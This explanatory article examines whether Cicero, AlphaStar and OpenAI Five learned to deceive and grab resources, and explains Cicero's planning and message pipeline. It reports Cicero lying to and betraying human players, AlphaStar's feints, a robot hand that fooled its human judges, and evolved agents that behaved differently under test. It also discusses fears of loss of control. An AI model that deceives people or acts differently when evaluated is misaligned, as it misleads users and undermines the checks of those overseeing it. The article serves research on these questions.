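# Deception and resource grabbing by game-playing AI: what Cicero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show about competitive training

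## The three games, the three systems and the terms of the dispute

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Cicero are AI systems that reached a high level at competitive strategy games between 2018 and 2022. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2, DeepMind built AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II, and Meta built Cicero for the board game Diplomacy. Players and researchers reported that the systems feinted, attacked early, seized resources and, in Cicero's case, turned on allies. Some readers of these reports see systems that learned to deceive and to grab resources because doing so helped them win, while others see competent play at games that require such moves. Much of the disagreement depends on what each game's rules allow and on what the word "deception" covers.

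### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 scoring provinces, called supply centres. Russia starts with four and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so taking centres lets a player support a larger force. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a player who controls 18 centres wins outright, though the survivors can agree to share a draw.

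Before every turn the players negotiate, often privately in twos and threes. They "may say anything they wish", and no spoken promise or written treaty is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Everyone can see the board, but players cannot see what the others have told one another in private or what orders they have just written. The only luck is in the draw for countries at the start.

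Negotiation matters in Diplomacy because players often need support from one another's units. All units are equally strong, and under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), an earlier edition, one unit cannot push another out of a province without support. A nearby unit gives support by giving up its own move, and it may belong to another player. A unit with one supporter has a strength of two and defeats an unsupported unit. A player with three units and several neighbours will soon want another player's support, and finds out whether a promise of support was kept only when the orders are read. Only one power can reach 18 centres, so a player who wants to win outright has to leave every alliance eventually.

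Meta's researchers entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league under an anonymous account between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Cicero combines a language model, which writes the messages, with a planning module, which picks the moves.

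### StarCraft II and AlphaStar

Competitive StarCraft II is usually a real-time match between two players. Each begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources that the player spends on more workers, soldiers, buildings and technology. A player who loses every building loses the match. Early on, players must divide their resources between economy and army. A worker takes time to gather as much as was spent on it, whereas a soldier can fight at once. A player who attacks early, or rushes, is trying to win before the opponent benefits from investing in workers.

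In StarCraft II, players see enemy units only where their own units can see them, so they have to send scouts to learn what the other side is building. A player wins by destroying the enemy base and may move troops in any way, including just to mislead the opponent. A two-player match has no alliances, so players cannot betray an ally as they can in Diplomacy.

AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz five games to none in December 2018, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement the following month. A later version, under tighter limits on what it could see and how fast it could act, played anonymously on the game's official server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that this version reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three playable races and was rated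 above 99.8% of ranked human players. That percentage is its place in the ranking, not its win rate. Against high-ranking players, AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games, by Scientific American's count.

### Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, with bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy's base called the ancient. Each player controls one hero. Small computer-run soldiers, called creeps, march towards the enemy base throughout the game, and a hero who kills them earns gold and experience. Gold buys equipment and experience unlocks stronger abilities, which help heroes destroy the towers that guard the approaches to the base. As in StarCraft, a team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. Teammates have to cooperate, but the two teams have nothing to bargain over.

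Gold in Dota 2 and resources in StarCraft are instrumental goals, meaning that players pursue them because they help to reach another goal. Supply centres in Diplomacy are different because they are both a source of force and the score itself. "Resource grabbing" therefore refers to collecting means in the two video games and to doing what the rules define as winning in Diplomacy.

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though in 3,140 of those wins the human side had abandoned the game before the end. The system played a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written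 scripts controlled matters such as the order in which heroes bought items.

### Policies, rewards and self-play

Each system is built around a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which an agent picks an action in each situation. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | o₁, …, oₜ) to each possible action a, given everything the agent has observed up to time t. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues used a network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, and a separate copy controlled each of the five heroes.

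Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers. The agent plays and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. AlphaStar received +1 for winning a match, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five also received reward for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, a practice called reward shaping. Neither scheme included a term for honesty or trickery. If a policy trained in this way feints, the most likely explanation is that similar actions came before wins often enough in training, which can happen without any wish to mislead.

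Much of the practice came from self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. Self-play gives the learner an opponent that improves at the same pace, but training can go in circles. DeepMind explained this with rock-paper-scissors in its second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019). An agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, without any real progress. To address this, DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league of varied opponents.

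Two properties of a game determine how much room it leaves for deception. The first is whether it is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so their rewards satisfy r₁ + r₂ = 0. Two-player StarCraft II is zero-sum, and so is Dota 2 if each team counts as one side. In such a game neither side has a reason to believe what the other says, and Bakhtin and colleagues write that communication has no value in purely adversarial games such as chess, Go and poker. The second property is imperfect information, which means that players cannot see everything relevant to their decisions. A StarCraft player can be wrong about where the enemy army is, and the opponent can profit from the mistake, whereas chess players can see where every piece stands, though they may still misjudge each other's plans.

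Diplomacy has hidden information and, unlike the two-sided games, gives players a reason to form alliances. England and France, for example, can both grow at Germany's expense. Messages have value because they are sometimes true, and a player whom nobody trusts will struggle to find support for an attack.

The difference also affects what self-play can achieve. In a balanced, finite, two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play methods converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears when the game involves cooperating with people. In Diplomacy without dialogue, Meta had already found that a self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly among several human players, because its play clashed with what potential allies expected. Meta therefore penalised departures from human behaviour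 when training Cicero.

The consequences of deception therefore differ across the three games. A StarCraft player whose feint fails loses time and perhaps some units, while a Diplomacy player caught lying can lose an ally and possibly the good opinion of others who hear about it. So although the rules of Diplomacy allow lying, how much it helps a player is an empirical question.

### Deception, lies, bluffs, feints and broken commitments

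The most widely used definition of deception in this dispute comes from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people or other agents. It defines deception as regularly causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than truth. A system meets this definition if its behaviour shows a pattern that tends to produce false beliefs, and some other outcome, such as winning, explains the pattern. The system does not need to have beliefs or goals.

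A chatbot that gets a date wrong by accident does not meet this definition of deception. On a natural reading, a StarCraft player whose army the enemy never scouts doesn't meet it either, because the enemy merely lacks information. The definition is practical because outsiders can apply it to game records without first settling whether a neural network believes anything. For the same reason, we learn little about what goes on inside a system by finding that it deceives in this sense.

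A lie is narrower. It is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. The official Diplomacy rules from Renegade Game Studios include one in a worked example. Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that it will move out. Germany orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. But Russia never meant to leave and orders its army to hold, so none of the three units moves.

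Suppose instead that Russia meant what it said, then talked to England, changed its mind and ordered the army to hold. The board would look the same, but Russia would have broken a commitment without lying. A broken commitment is a stated move that the speaker does not then make, whatever the reason. Park and colleagues draw a similar line when they require the speaker of an honest commitment both to mean it at the time and to keep it later. Comparing the message with the orders is enough to find a broken commitment. Showing a lie also requires knowing what the speaker planned when the message went out. For a program, that means finding something inside it, such as a stored plan, that can stand in for the speaker's belief.

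Players can bluff and feint without using language. To bluff is to act as if one's position were stronger than it is. A poker player bluffs by betting heavily on a weak hand so that an opponent with a better hand folds, and Park and colleagues cite Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, for bluffing human players. A feint is a visible move meant to draw the opponent away from the real attack. A StarCraft player might send a few soldiers to the front of the enemy base while the main force flies round to the back. Park and colleagues attribute feints to AlphaStar. Intent is again hard to establish, because a detachment that marches forward and turns back may have been a decoy or an attack that the policy abandoned when the odds changed.

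One incident can fall under several of these categories. A lie counts as deception in Park and colleagues' sense only when it is part of a pattern.

### Ability, behaviour in the game and disposition

Writers on these systems often treat three different claims as one: that a system can deceive, that it does deceive in its game, and that it would deceive outside the game.

The first claim concerns ability, and one clear case is enough to establish it. The second concerns behaviour under particular rules. Supporting it requires knowing how often the system misled others, over how many games, and preferably how often human players did so in the same position. Striking exchanges picked from a transcript cannot establish these rates. The third claim concerns a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Evidence for it must come from more than one kind of situation,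 including some where the rules do not encourage deception and winning is not the goal.

Park and colleagues move quickly from behaviour to capability when they write: "Various AI systems have learned to deceive humans. This capability creates risk." The risks they list, including fraud and election tampering, lie outside any game. The game cases alone cannot support the whole inference, but their survey also covers language models in other settings.

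The third claim is hard even to state for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, because neither can act outside its game. AlphaStar's policy takes in StarCraft observations and outputs StarCraft commands, and OpenAI Five is limited to Dota 2 in the same way. Cicero writes English, but its messages depend on a Diplomacy board and a set of planned moves. Worries about dispositions that start from these systems are therefore about the training method and what it would do to a system that acts in many settings, such as a general-purpose language model.

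## Three readings of what the games show

People disagree about what the same papers and game records show. Some take them as a warning that training a system to win can also teach it to deceive, whatever its developers intend. Others argue that the systems made moves their games allow, and that a system that can only play Diplomacy does nothing outside the game. A third reading is that Cicero was worse at deceiving than the people it beat, and won by moving its units well. Most of the argument is about Cicero because it was the only one of the three that talked to its opponents.

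### The warning

Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, doubted Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" from the start. He told Courthouse News that it sounded too rosy, since Diplomacy players gain an advantage by betraying allies at pivotal moments and Cicero had finished in the top 10%. He and Simon Goldstein, Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks searched the game records Meta had released and found what they considered many cases of deception. They released their survey as a preprint in 2023 and published it in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024.

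Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems to do well at a task, such as winning a game or earning a person's approval.
2. In many tasks, a system can do better by causing false beliefs in others.
3. Training can therefore produce deception that nobody asked for.
4. Meta tried to make Cicero honest, and Cicero deceived people anyway.
5. Developers therefore cannot count on keeping deception out of the systems they train, and the danger will grow as those systems become more capable.

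Park claims, with some caution, that training causes deception. He told Courthouse News that developers do not confidently understand what causes deception, but that it generally arises because a deceptive strategy turned out to be the best way to do well in training. The survey collects cases that fit this explanation but does not test it on Cicero, which would require changing the reward and retraining the system.

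Some of the cases come from outside competitive games. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using human approval as the reward. The human judges saw the scene from only one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Lehman and colleagues ran a simulation of evolution and removed any variant that reproduced too fast in a test environment. The agents evolved to reproduce slowly during the test and quickly otherwise. No rules of play permitted these tricks, so the cases count against the objection that AI systems deceive only in games that encourage it. But neither case involved an opponent, so they are stronger evidence about training a system on any measured outcome than about competition in particular.

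A negotiation program that Lewis and colleagues built at Meta in 2017 is closer to Diplomacy. It pretended to want items it had no use for, so that it could later give them up as if making a concession. Its developers wrote that it had learned to deceive without anyone designing it to.

Cicero is the leading example because Meta tried to prevent it from deceiving and failed. Meta trained the system on messages it had selected as truthful, and trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves. In a summary on Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, Park says that Meta "failed to train its AI to win honestly". Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham questioned this part of the argument in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, a collection of academics' comments. He thought the survey gave too little detail to tell whether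 the systems had gone beyond the limits that programmers set or whether the limits were imprecise. Meta fell short of its aim either way, but imprecise limits are an ordinary engineering fault that developers may be able to fix. It would be more worrying if training to win had defeated a safeguard that covered the behaviour.

Park and colleagues care about behaviour more than inner belief. To judge risk, they ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive if a person did it. They also argue that their conclusion holds on several views of AI minds. Functionalists define a mental state by its function in a system, so they can allow that some AI systems have beliefs and goals. Shanahan and colleagues propose that a language model only plays roles, but a model can play a deceptive role. Even someone who thinks that a model merely predicts the next word can ask whether its predictions give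 people true or false beliefs. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds told the Science Media Centre that, given their definition, the case for deceptive behaviour was convincing. He added that such behaviour was "entirely unsurprising" in systems trained on games where deception is a key part of winning.

The weakest step in the argument is from the game to the world. Park and colleagues argue that the research behind systems such as AlphaStar and Cicero can feed into commercial products and open-source models, and that successors to Cicero might advise politicians and business leaders. This is their answer to the objection that such systems are harmless because they can only be used to play their games. When Cicero came out, Toyama, an AI expert at the University of Michigan, raised a similar worry, telling Business Report (2022) that criminals could copy its public code and use its negotiating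 skills to write emails that swindle people. These worries are about what people may do with a capability, and they would apply even if Cicero had no disposition to deceive.

Park and colleagues also worry that humans could lose control of AI systems, a concern that involves resources and power as well as deception. They argue that a system will usually do better at its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays in operation and gains influence over people, and that deception can help it do both. Collecting gold in Dota 2 and building new bases in StarCraft II are instrumental goals of the same kind on a small scale. The comparison extends to seeking power outside the game only for a system whose goals extend beyond the match.

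Park tells people who call him a doomsayer that we can dismiss the problem only if we expect AI's ability to deceive to stay near its current level. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception*, which lists the survey among its resources, warns that deception could lead to loss of control of AI systems.

### The bounded-play reading

In a statement to Agence France-Presse, carried by the Taipei Times (2024), Meta did not contest that Cicero had deceived people. It called the work "purely a research project", said its researchers had trained the models "solely to play the game Diplomacy", and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. As reported, Meta described Cicero's purpose but did not address whether "largely honest" was an accurate description.

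The case for bounded play rests on two premises. The first is that people who play Diplomacy or poker accept that others may mislead them. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that bluffing is as common in poker as backstabbing is in Diplomacy, that the rules allow both, and that human players know it. If so, a player who deceives an opponent is playing well and wrongs nobody. The second premise is that these systems exist only inside their games. Cicero, for example, never meets a customer or patient it could lie to. On this view, the game records show skill at a game and are no evidence of how the system would behave elsewhere, because it never operates elsewhere.

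In the same collection, Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London argued that the systems were doing what they were supposed to do, because their designers had placed them in environments where deception can be an advantage. He was more surprised that the designers "did not see or want to see" this coming, and he argued that the people who set the goals share responsibility. Rovatsos likewise thought that designers who want to avoid deception have to remove it as an option.

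In *AI deception?*, a post on the blog Language Log, Liberman (2024) pointed out that people have written programs to play poker and bridge for decades, and that nobody attributed human motives to those programs the way people do now. He thought there was more to consider than how the programs behave, but he did not conclude that attributing such motives now is wrong.

The argument from consent has a gap in Cicero's case. Rovatsos says that people who play against an AI should know that it can deceive them. Cicero's opponents in the online league had accepted that other players might lie, but they did not know that one of those players was a program. It is also unclear how far their consent extends. Diplomacy players expect lies about where a fleet is going. But Cicero also explained an absence by saying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, which Park and colleagues list as a lie.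 That falsehood was about whether the other player was talking to a human. The rules let players say anything they wish, but they were presumably written with human players in mind.

Meta also made claims in 2022 that fit poorly with its later reply. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, told Business Report that the goal was "AI that can cooperate with humans in the real world". Meta called the project "a breakthrough in cooperative AI" on its website. If Cicero's success at Diplomacy is evidence about cooperation outside the game, its deceptions are evidence about deception there. Someone who believes play in Diplomacy is not evidence about behavior elsewhere can consistently set both aside, but counting only the cooperation is harder to defend.

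Someone can think lying at Diplomacy is banal and still object to how Meta described it. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, another of the developers, saying that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" because its messages match what it currently plans. That covers only the plan at the time of each message. If a program makes a new plan after each message, every promise can be accurate when sent and the ally can still end up undefended a few minutes later. Outside readers took away a stronger claim. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, which drew on a close reading of Meta's paper, called the system "almost entirely honest".

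The lie itself matters little because only a board game is at stake, but the euphemism matters more. If developers call a harmless betrayal a change of mind, they and their readers will be worse at recognising a harmful betrayal. Some of Meta's critics also fail to separate betrayal from a change of mind. Park and colleagues count a commitment as honest only if the speaker later keeps it, so someone who changed plans for a good reason and gave fair warning would count as dishonest. People who hold the bounded-play reading can therefore ask both sides to draw finer distinctions and pay more attention to how much harm a given deception does.

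### The deflationary reading

The warning and the bounded-play reading both start from the assumption that Cicero was good at deceiving people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) questions this. Newspapers had credited Cicero with negotiation and trickery, but Meta's evaluation measured whether it won, and a player can win at Diplomacy with excellent tactics and mediocre conversation. If language were a main source of Cicero's strength, Cicero should do worse without language, and its messages should often change what people do.

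To test whether Cicero needs language, the researchers ran 180 games among copies of the system. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. The messages were Cicero's ordinary English in 60 games, stripped-down statements about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the last 60. The researchers compared how many supply centres the copies held. The best type of message was worth about 0.2 of a centre more than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, so there may have been no benefit. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres.

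This is good evidence that Cicero does not need to talk to play well against copies of itself. It is weaker evidence about games with people, because the copies may have responded little to messages. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Human opponents might respond more to a well-chosen message. The researchers therefore also ran 24 games with human players. Cicero won 20 of them, but it broke commitments less often per message and persuaded people less often than the humans did.

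May told Lee that Cicero's messages during a game are "garbage", meaning that they repeat the sort of thing Diplomacy players have said before and do not reflect what Cicero is doing. He attributes its success to its choice of moves.

Cicero may have had other advantages that don't involve deception. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary on the system, points out that humans are rather bad at Diplomacy tactics and that a program can write detailed answers to all six opponents throughout the game. Human players can't keep this up when turns last five minutes, and a player who suddenly goes quiet looks like one who is about to attack. This complicates the claim that tactics explain everything, because prompt, friendly messages might keep neighbours calm even if they never persuade anyone to make a particular move. A count of successful persuasion would miss that effect.

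The deflationary reading and the warning conflict less than they seem to, because Cicero could have deceived people many times and still have done so less often than a human would. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment as deception even when the speaker did not intend to mislead, because it changes the listener's beliefs. Park and colleagues take a similar behavioural approach.

The readings differ on whether the false beliefs served a purpose, as Park and colleagues' definition requires. If Cicero's messages barely affected its results, it is hard to argue that it misled people in order to win. May's remarks suggest instead that its messages and moves were only loosely connected. An ally who relied on a meaningless promise would still have been misled, but the case would no longer be evidence that training to win produces deception.

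The deflationary reading covers only one system from 2022, and it is not very reassuring about later ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat weak deception as a shortcoming, and they list deception and persuasion among the skills a program would need to master Diplomacy. A larger language model was also an obvious way to improve Cicero. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, when GPT-3 had already reached 175 billion in 2020. The deflationary reading also does not apply to AlphaStar's feints, which did not depend on language.

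### The questions that divide the readings

These positions differ on whether the systems deceived, what produced the behaviour, whether it reveals a disposition, and whether it transfers to situations outside the game. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Whether the systems deceived depends partly on how often they misled other players, since a single lie does not make a pattern. It would support the warning if Cicero misled people often, did so when it stood to gain, and gained as a result. A rate close to that of human players in the same positions would look like ordinary play and favour the bounded-play reading. A much lower rate, with little effect on the score, would favour the deflationary reading. For AlphaStar, the useful evidence would be replays in which decoys repeatedly draw defenders away from the main attack.

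The cause is harder to establish, because the same false message can arise in several ways. The reward for winning may have favoured it, the language model may have copied it from human players, or Meta's honesty measures may have failed to cover it. The warning and the bounded-play reading both predict deception where it helps an agent win. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes agents that outperformed honest negotiators by breaking agreements, and others that punished them for it. A better test of the two readings is to forbid deception in a game that rewards it. If deception persists under a rule that clearly covers it, the warning gains support. If a precise rule stops it, the designers had left the option open, as Rovatsos suggests. If Cicero's false statements were mostly stock phrases unconnected to its plans, the deflationary reading explains them best.

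The warning about a disposition to deceive would be stronger if a system kept deceiving after the rules forbade it, or when honesty would have put it at almost no disadvantage. If it stopped as soon as the rules no longer allowed deception, that would fit the bounded-play reading. If its honesty varied with no clear relation to what it stood to gain, it might have no stable tendency, which would fit the deflationary reading. Researchers could run such tests on Cicero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five only by changing the rules of the games.

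Transfer is a question about the training method, so experiments on other systems can help answer it. One could train a general-purpose language model on competitive games and compare its behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after. More deception on those tasks would support the warning, even if Cicero itself was harmless. No change would support the bounded-play reading, at least for that model and those games. If the model won more games without getting better at misleading or persuading people, the deflationary account of Cicero would apply more widely. The experiment should also test whether the trained model deceives people unprompted or only when asked. Deception only on request would support Toyama's fear of misuse, but would give much less support to the fear of losing control. Researchers have begun running such experiments on language models.

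## How Cicero chose its moves and its messages

Whether Cicero could send messages that didn't match its moves depends on how Meta connected its planning module to its language model. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this connection in their paper and its technical supplement.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose Cicero is playing France and the five minutes of negotiation before a turn have just begun.

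1. An imitation model, a network that has learned to predict what human players do, takes in the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations. It estimates how likely each player is to enter each set of orders.
2. The planning module adjusts those estimates, because players also lean towards moves that are good for them. It then picks the orders that should serve Cicero best against the predicted moves.
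3. Cicero forms an intent for the player it is about to address, say England. The intent contains the orders Cicero now plans, the orders it hopes England will enter, and likely orders for both on the next turn.
4. The language model drafts messages to England that fit the intent.
5. A series of filters rejects drafts that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero sends one that survives.
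6. Each time Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again, and the intent may change.
7. When time runs out, Cicero enters the orders from its latest plan.

In step 3, the planning module considers only orders that England is reasonably likely to enter and that people might discuss at that point. It then chooses among these based only on Cicero's expected score. Cicero therefore tends to propose orders that the other player could accept, but selects the ones that benefit Cicero most.

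In one of the paper's examples, Cicero is playing France and has offered to end a long fight with England. Its next moves depend on England's reply. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England will withdraw, so it pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero expects an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England agrees on the condition that Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because leaving would expose it too much.

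### Why self-play alone failed with human allies

Meta first tried self-play on Diplomacy without dialogue, where players communicate only through their orders. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA with no human data. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA took 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

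DORA did much worse in the seven-player game. A single copy playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, scored 11.0% of the points, less than an equal share of one seventh, or 14.3%. With the numbers reversed, a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. So DORA played very well among copies of itself, but it did badly even among copies of a second DORA that the researchers trained from a different random start. A lone copy of one version scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

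The likely reason is how support works. A supporting order has no effect unless it exactly matches the move it is meant to help, so two allies who want to attack a third player must agree on who attacks, who supports and where. Several plans may be equally good, but both allies have to choose the same one. Agents that train together develop shared habits for choosing. Each set of habits can be an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own play. In seven-player Diplomacy, an agent with one set of habits can fail among players who have another.

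A tournament with human players confirmed the problem. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 200 games, again without dialogue, each with one program and six people. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-High, which also trained by self-play but was penalized for departing from human habits, scored 27% and ranked first. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the result does not prove that Diplodocus-High was better than the best humans, but it clearly played better with humans than DORA did. Starting from human play and then training without the penalty helped much less. In games among programs, an agent trained that way scored 15%, against 28% for Diplodocus-High.

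Pure imitation has a different weakness, which is that a player that simply followed an imitation model would be easy to manipulate. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which England was about to convoy an army to Norway, a move to which the imitation model gave a probability of about 94%. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model switched to Belgium with 85% probability. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one.

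### The planning rule

Meta needed a method that would pursue points without losing touch with human habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had introduced one, called piKL. It treats each player i as maximising

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the share of the points that player i can expect at the end of the game. The anchor policy τᵢ is the imitation model's estimate of what a person would do on this board after these conversations. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy is from the anchor:

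D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σₐ πᵢ(a) · log(πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a))

The penalty is zero when the player's strategy is identical to the predicted human strategy. The number λ sets how heavily the player is penalized for moving away from human play. With a larger λ, the player stays closer to human habits and gives less weight to gaining points.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the policy that maximises U gives each action a the probability

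πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · exp(uᵢ(a) / λ)

piKL makes an action more likely the more often people choose it and the more it is worth. The other players are adjusting too, so piKL repeats the calculation many times. In each round, it calculates every player's response to the others' average policy so far, then blends that response into that player's own average.

In an invented position, betraying an ally is worth 0.30 of the points, staying loyal is worth 0.25, and people betray 10% of the time. With λ = 0.1, betrayal has a weight of 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.0 and loyalty has a weight of 0.9 × e^2.5 ≈ 11.0, so the probability of betrayal is about 15%. With λ = 0.01, the difference between the exponents is ten times as large, and the probability of betrayal rises to about 94%.

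Cicero used this form to predict other players. In each round of the calculation, it drew λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, so that its predictions would cover both people who follow custom closely and people who take every advantage. The player in the invented position would betray about 12% of the time at the top of that range and almost always at the bottom. Meta also scaled λ up when the value of a position was especially uncertain. Cicero predicted what a player would do from what people usually do after a similar conversation and from what that player stood to gain by doing something else, with no separate check for lies in incoming messages.

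For its own moves, Cicero used a related rule that involves no chance:

choose the action a that maximises uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) + λ · log τᵢ(a), with λ = 0.003

This picks the action that the earlier formula would make most probable at that λ. In the invented position, betrayal scores 0.30 + 0.003 × log 0.1 ≈ 0.293, and loyalty scores 0.25 + 0.003 × log 0.9 ≈ 0.250, so Cicero would betray every time. Nine people in ten stay loyal, but this lowers betrayal's score relative to loyalty's by less than 0.007. Loyalty would score higher only if betrayal offered a smaller gain than that.

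Human habits had more influence at two other points. Cicero compared only 35 sets of orders for each player. It selected them from a larger pool by their probability under the imitation model, so a move that hardly anyone would make after such a conversation was unlikely to be included. On the first turn, Meta multiplied the λ values by ten to make Cicero's openings as varied as human ones. With λ = 0.03, loyalty would have the higher figure in the invented example, at 0.247 against 0.231.

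Meta used a smaller λ for Cicero's own move than for most of its predictions. Meta wanted conversation to strongly affect Cicero's predictions of other players' moves, while leaving Cicero free to depart from the usual human move when that move was poor. As a result, Cicero generally predicted that other players would follow what they had said more closely than it followed its own words. The rule has no term for betrayal or honesty, so if Cicero broke an agreement, it was because the orders that did so had the highest total.

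The values came from a network that Meta trained through self-play, on games among copies of the agent, using a version of piKL to keep their moves close to human play. The copies exchanged no messages, because simulating conversations in all those games would have taken too much computation. The value network takes in the board and recent orders and estimates each player's final share of the points. In simulated games against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% with this network and 25.8% with one trained only on human games.

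Players negotiate in private, so if Cicero and Austria are planning to attack Turkey, a prediction of Turkey's orders should not assume that Turkey knows. Cicero therefore ran a separate calculation for each opponent, using only the messages it had exchanged with that player. It then sampled 1,000 combinations of the predicted moves and gave more weight to those that players would be likely to coordinate by talking to one another.

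### Teaching the language model to write about a plan

Cicero's language model began as an existing network with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text. Meta trained it further on games from the website webDiplomacy. The site supplied 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, with a total of 12.9 million messages. The model learned to predict each message from its context, which included the sender's conversations so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale of one to five. During play, Meta set the rating to five so that Cicero would write like the stronger players.

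This would have been enough to make Cicero sound like a Diplomacy player, but its messages would have had no connection to its plans. To connect them, Meta attached an intent to every message in the training data. The simplest label would have been the orders that the sender and recipient actually entered at the end of the turn, but those orders don't always match what the sender wrote. If a human player promised to leave Prussia and then stayed, the model would learn to write "I will leave" when the plan is to stay. The orders would also be the wrong label for a sincere message if the sender changed plans after a later conversation.

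To solve this, Meta trained a second model to infer which orders a message implied. For each turn in the data, a dialogue model estimated how likely the next turn was to open with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". Meta discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the second model on the rest, the "truthful" subset. When it labelled a message, Meta hid all later messages and added an invented line from each player saying they had entered the orders, so that the model would treat the matter as agreed. On 194 messages that researchers had labelled by hand, the inferred orders included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version. Discarding the suspect turns accounted for the last four points of that improvement.

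Meta used the selected messages to train the labelling model. The language model learned from the wider collection, including the lies, so the claim that Meta trained Cicero on truthful messages is only loosely true. If the labelling worked, a lie about leaving Prussia was labelled "leave Prussia" and became another example of how to announce that move. The detector was also crude, since lies that victims rarely notice or complain about would have received low scores and stayed in the subset.

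The intents made messages fit Cicero's plans better. Two expert players rated unfiltered messages that different versions of the model wrote for 126 situations. Both had co-written the paper, but they did not know which version had written which message. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan when the model had received an intent, compared with 83% when it had received only the conversation and the game state.

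### The filters

Because Cicero wrote messages from its true plan, a message to Germany could give away a planned attack on Germany. People also seldom tell their victims the truth about an attack, so the training data contained few such messages, and Cicero sometimes had to write from an unfamiliar intent.

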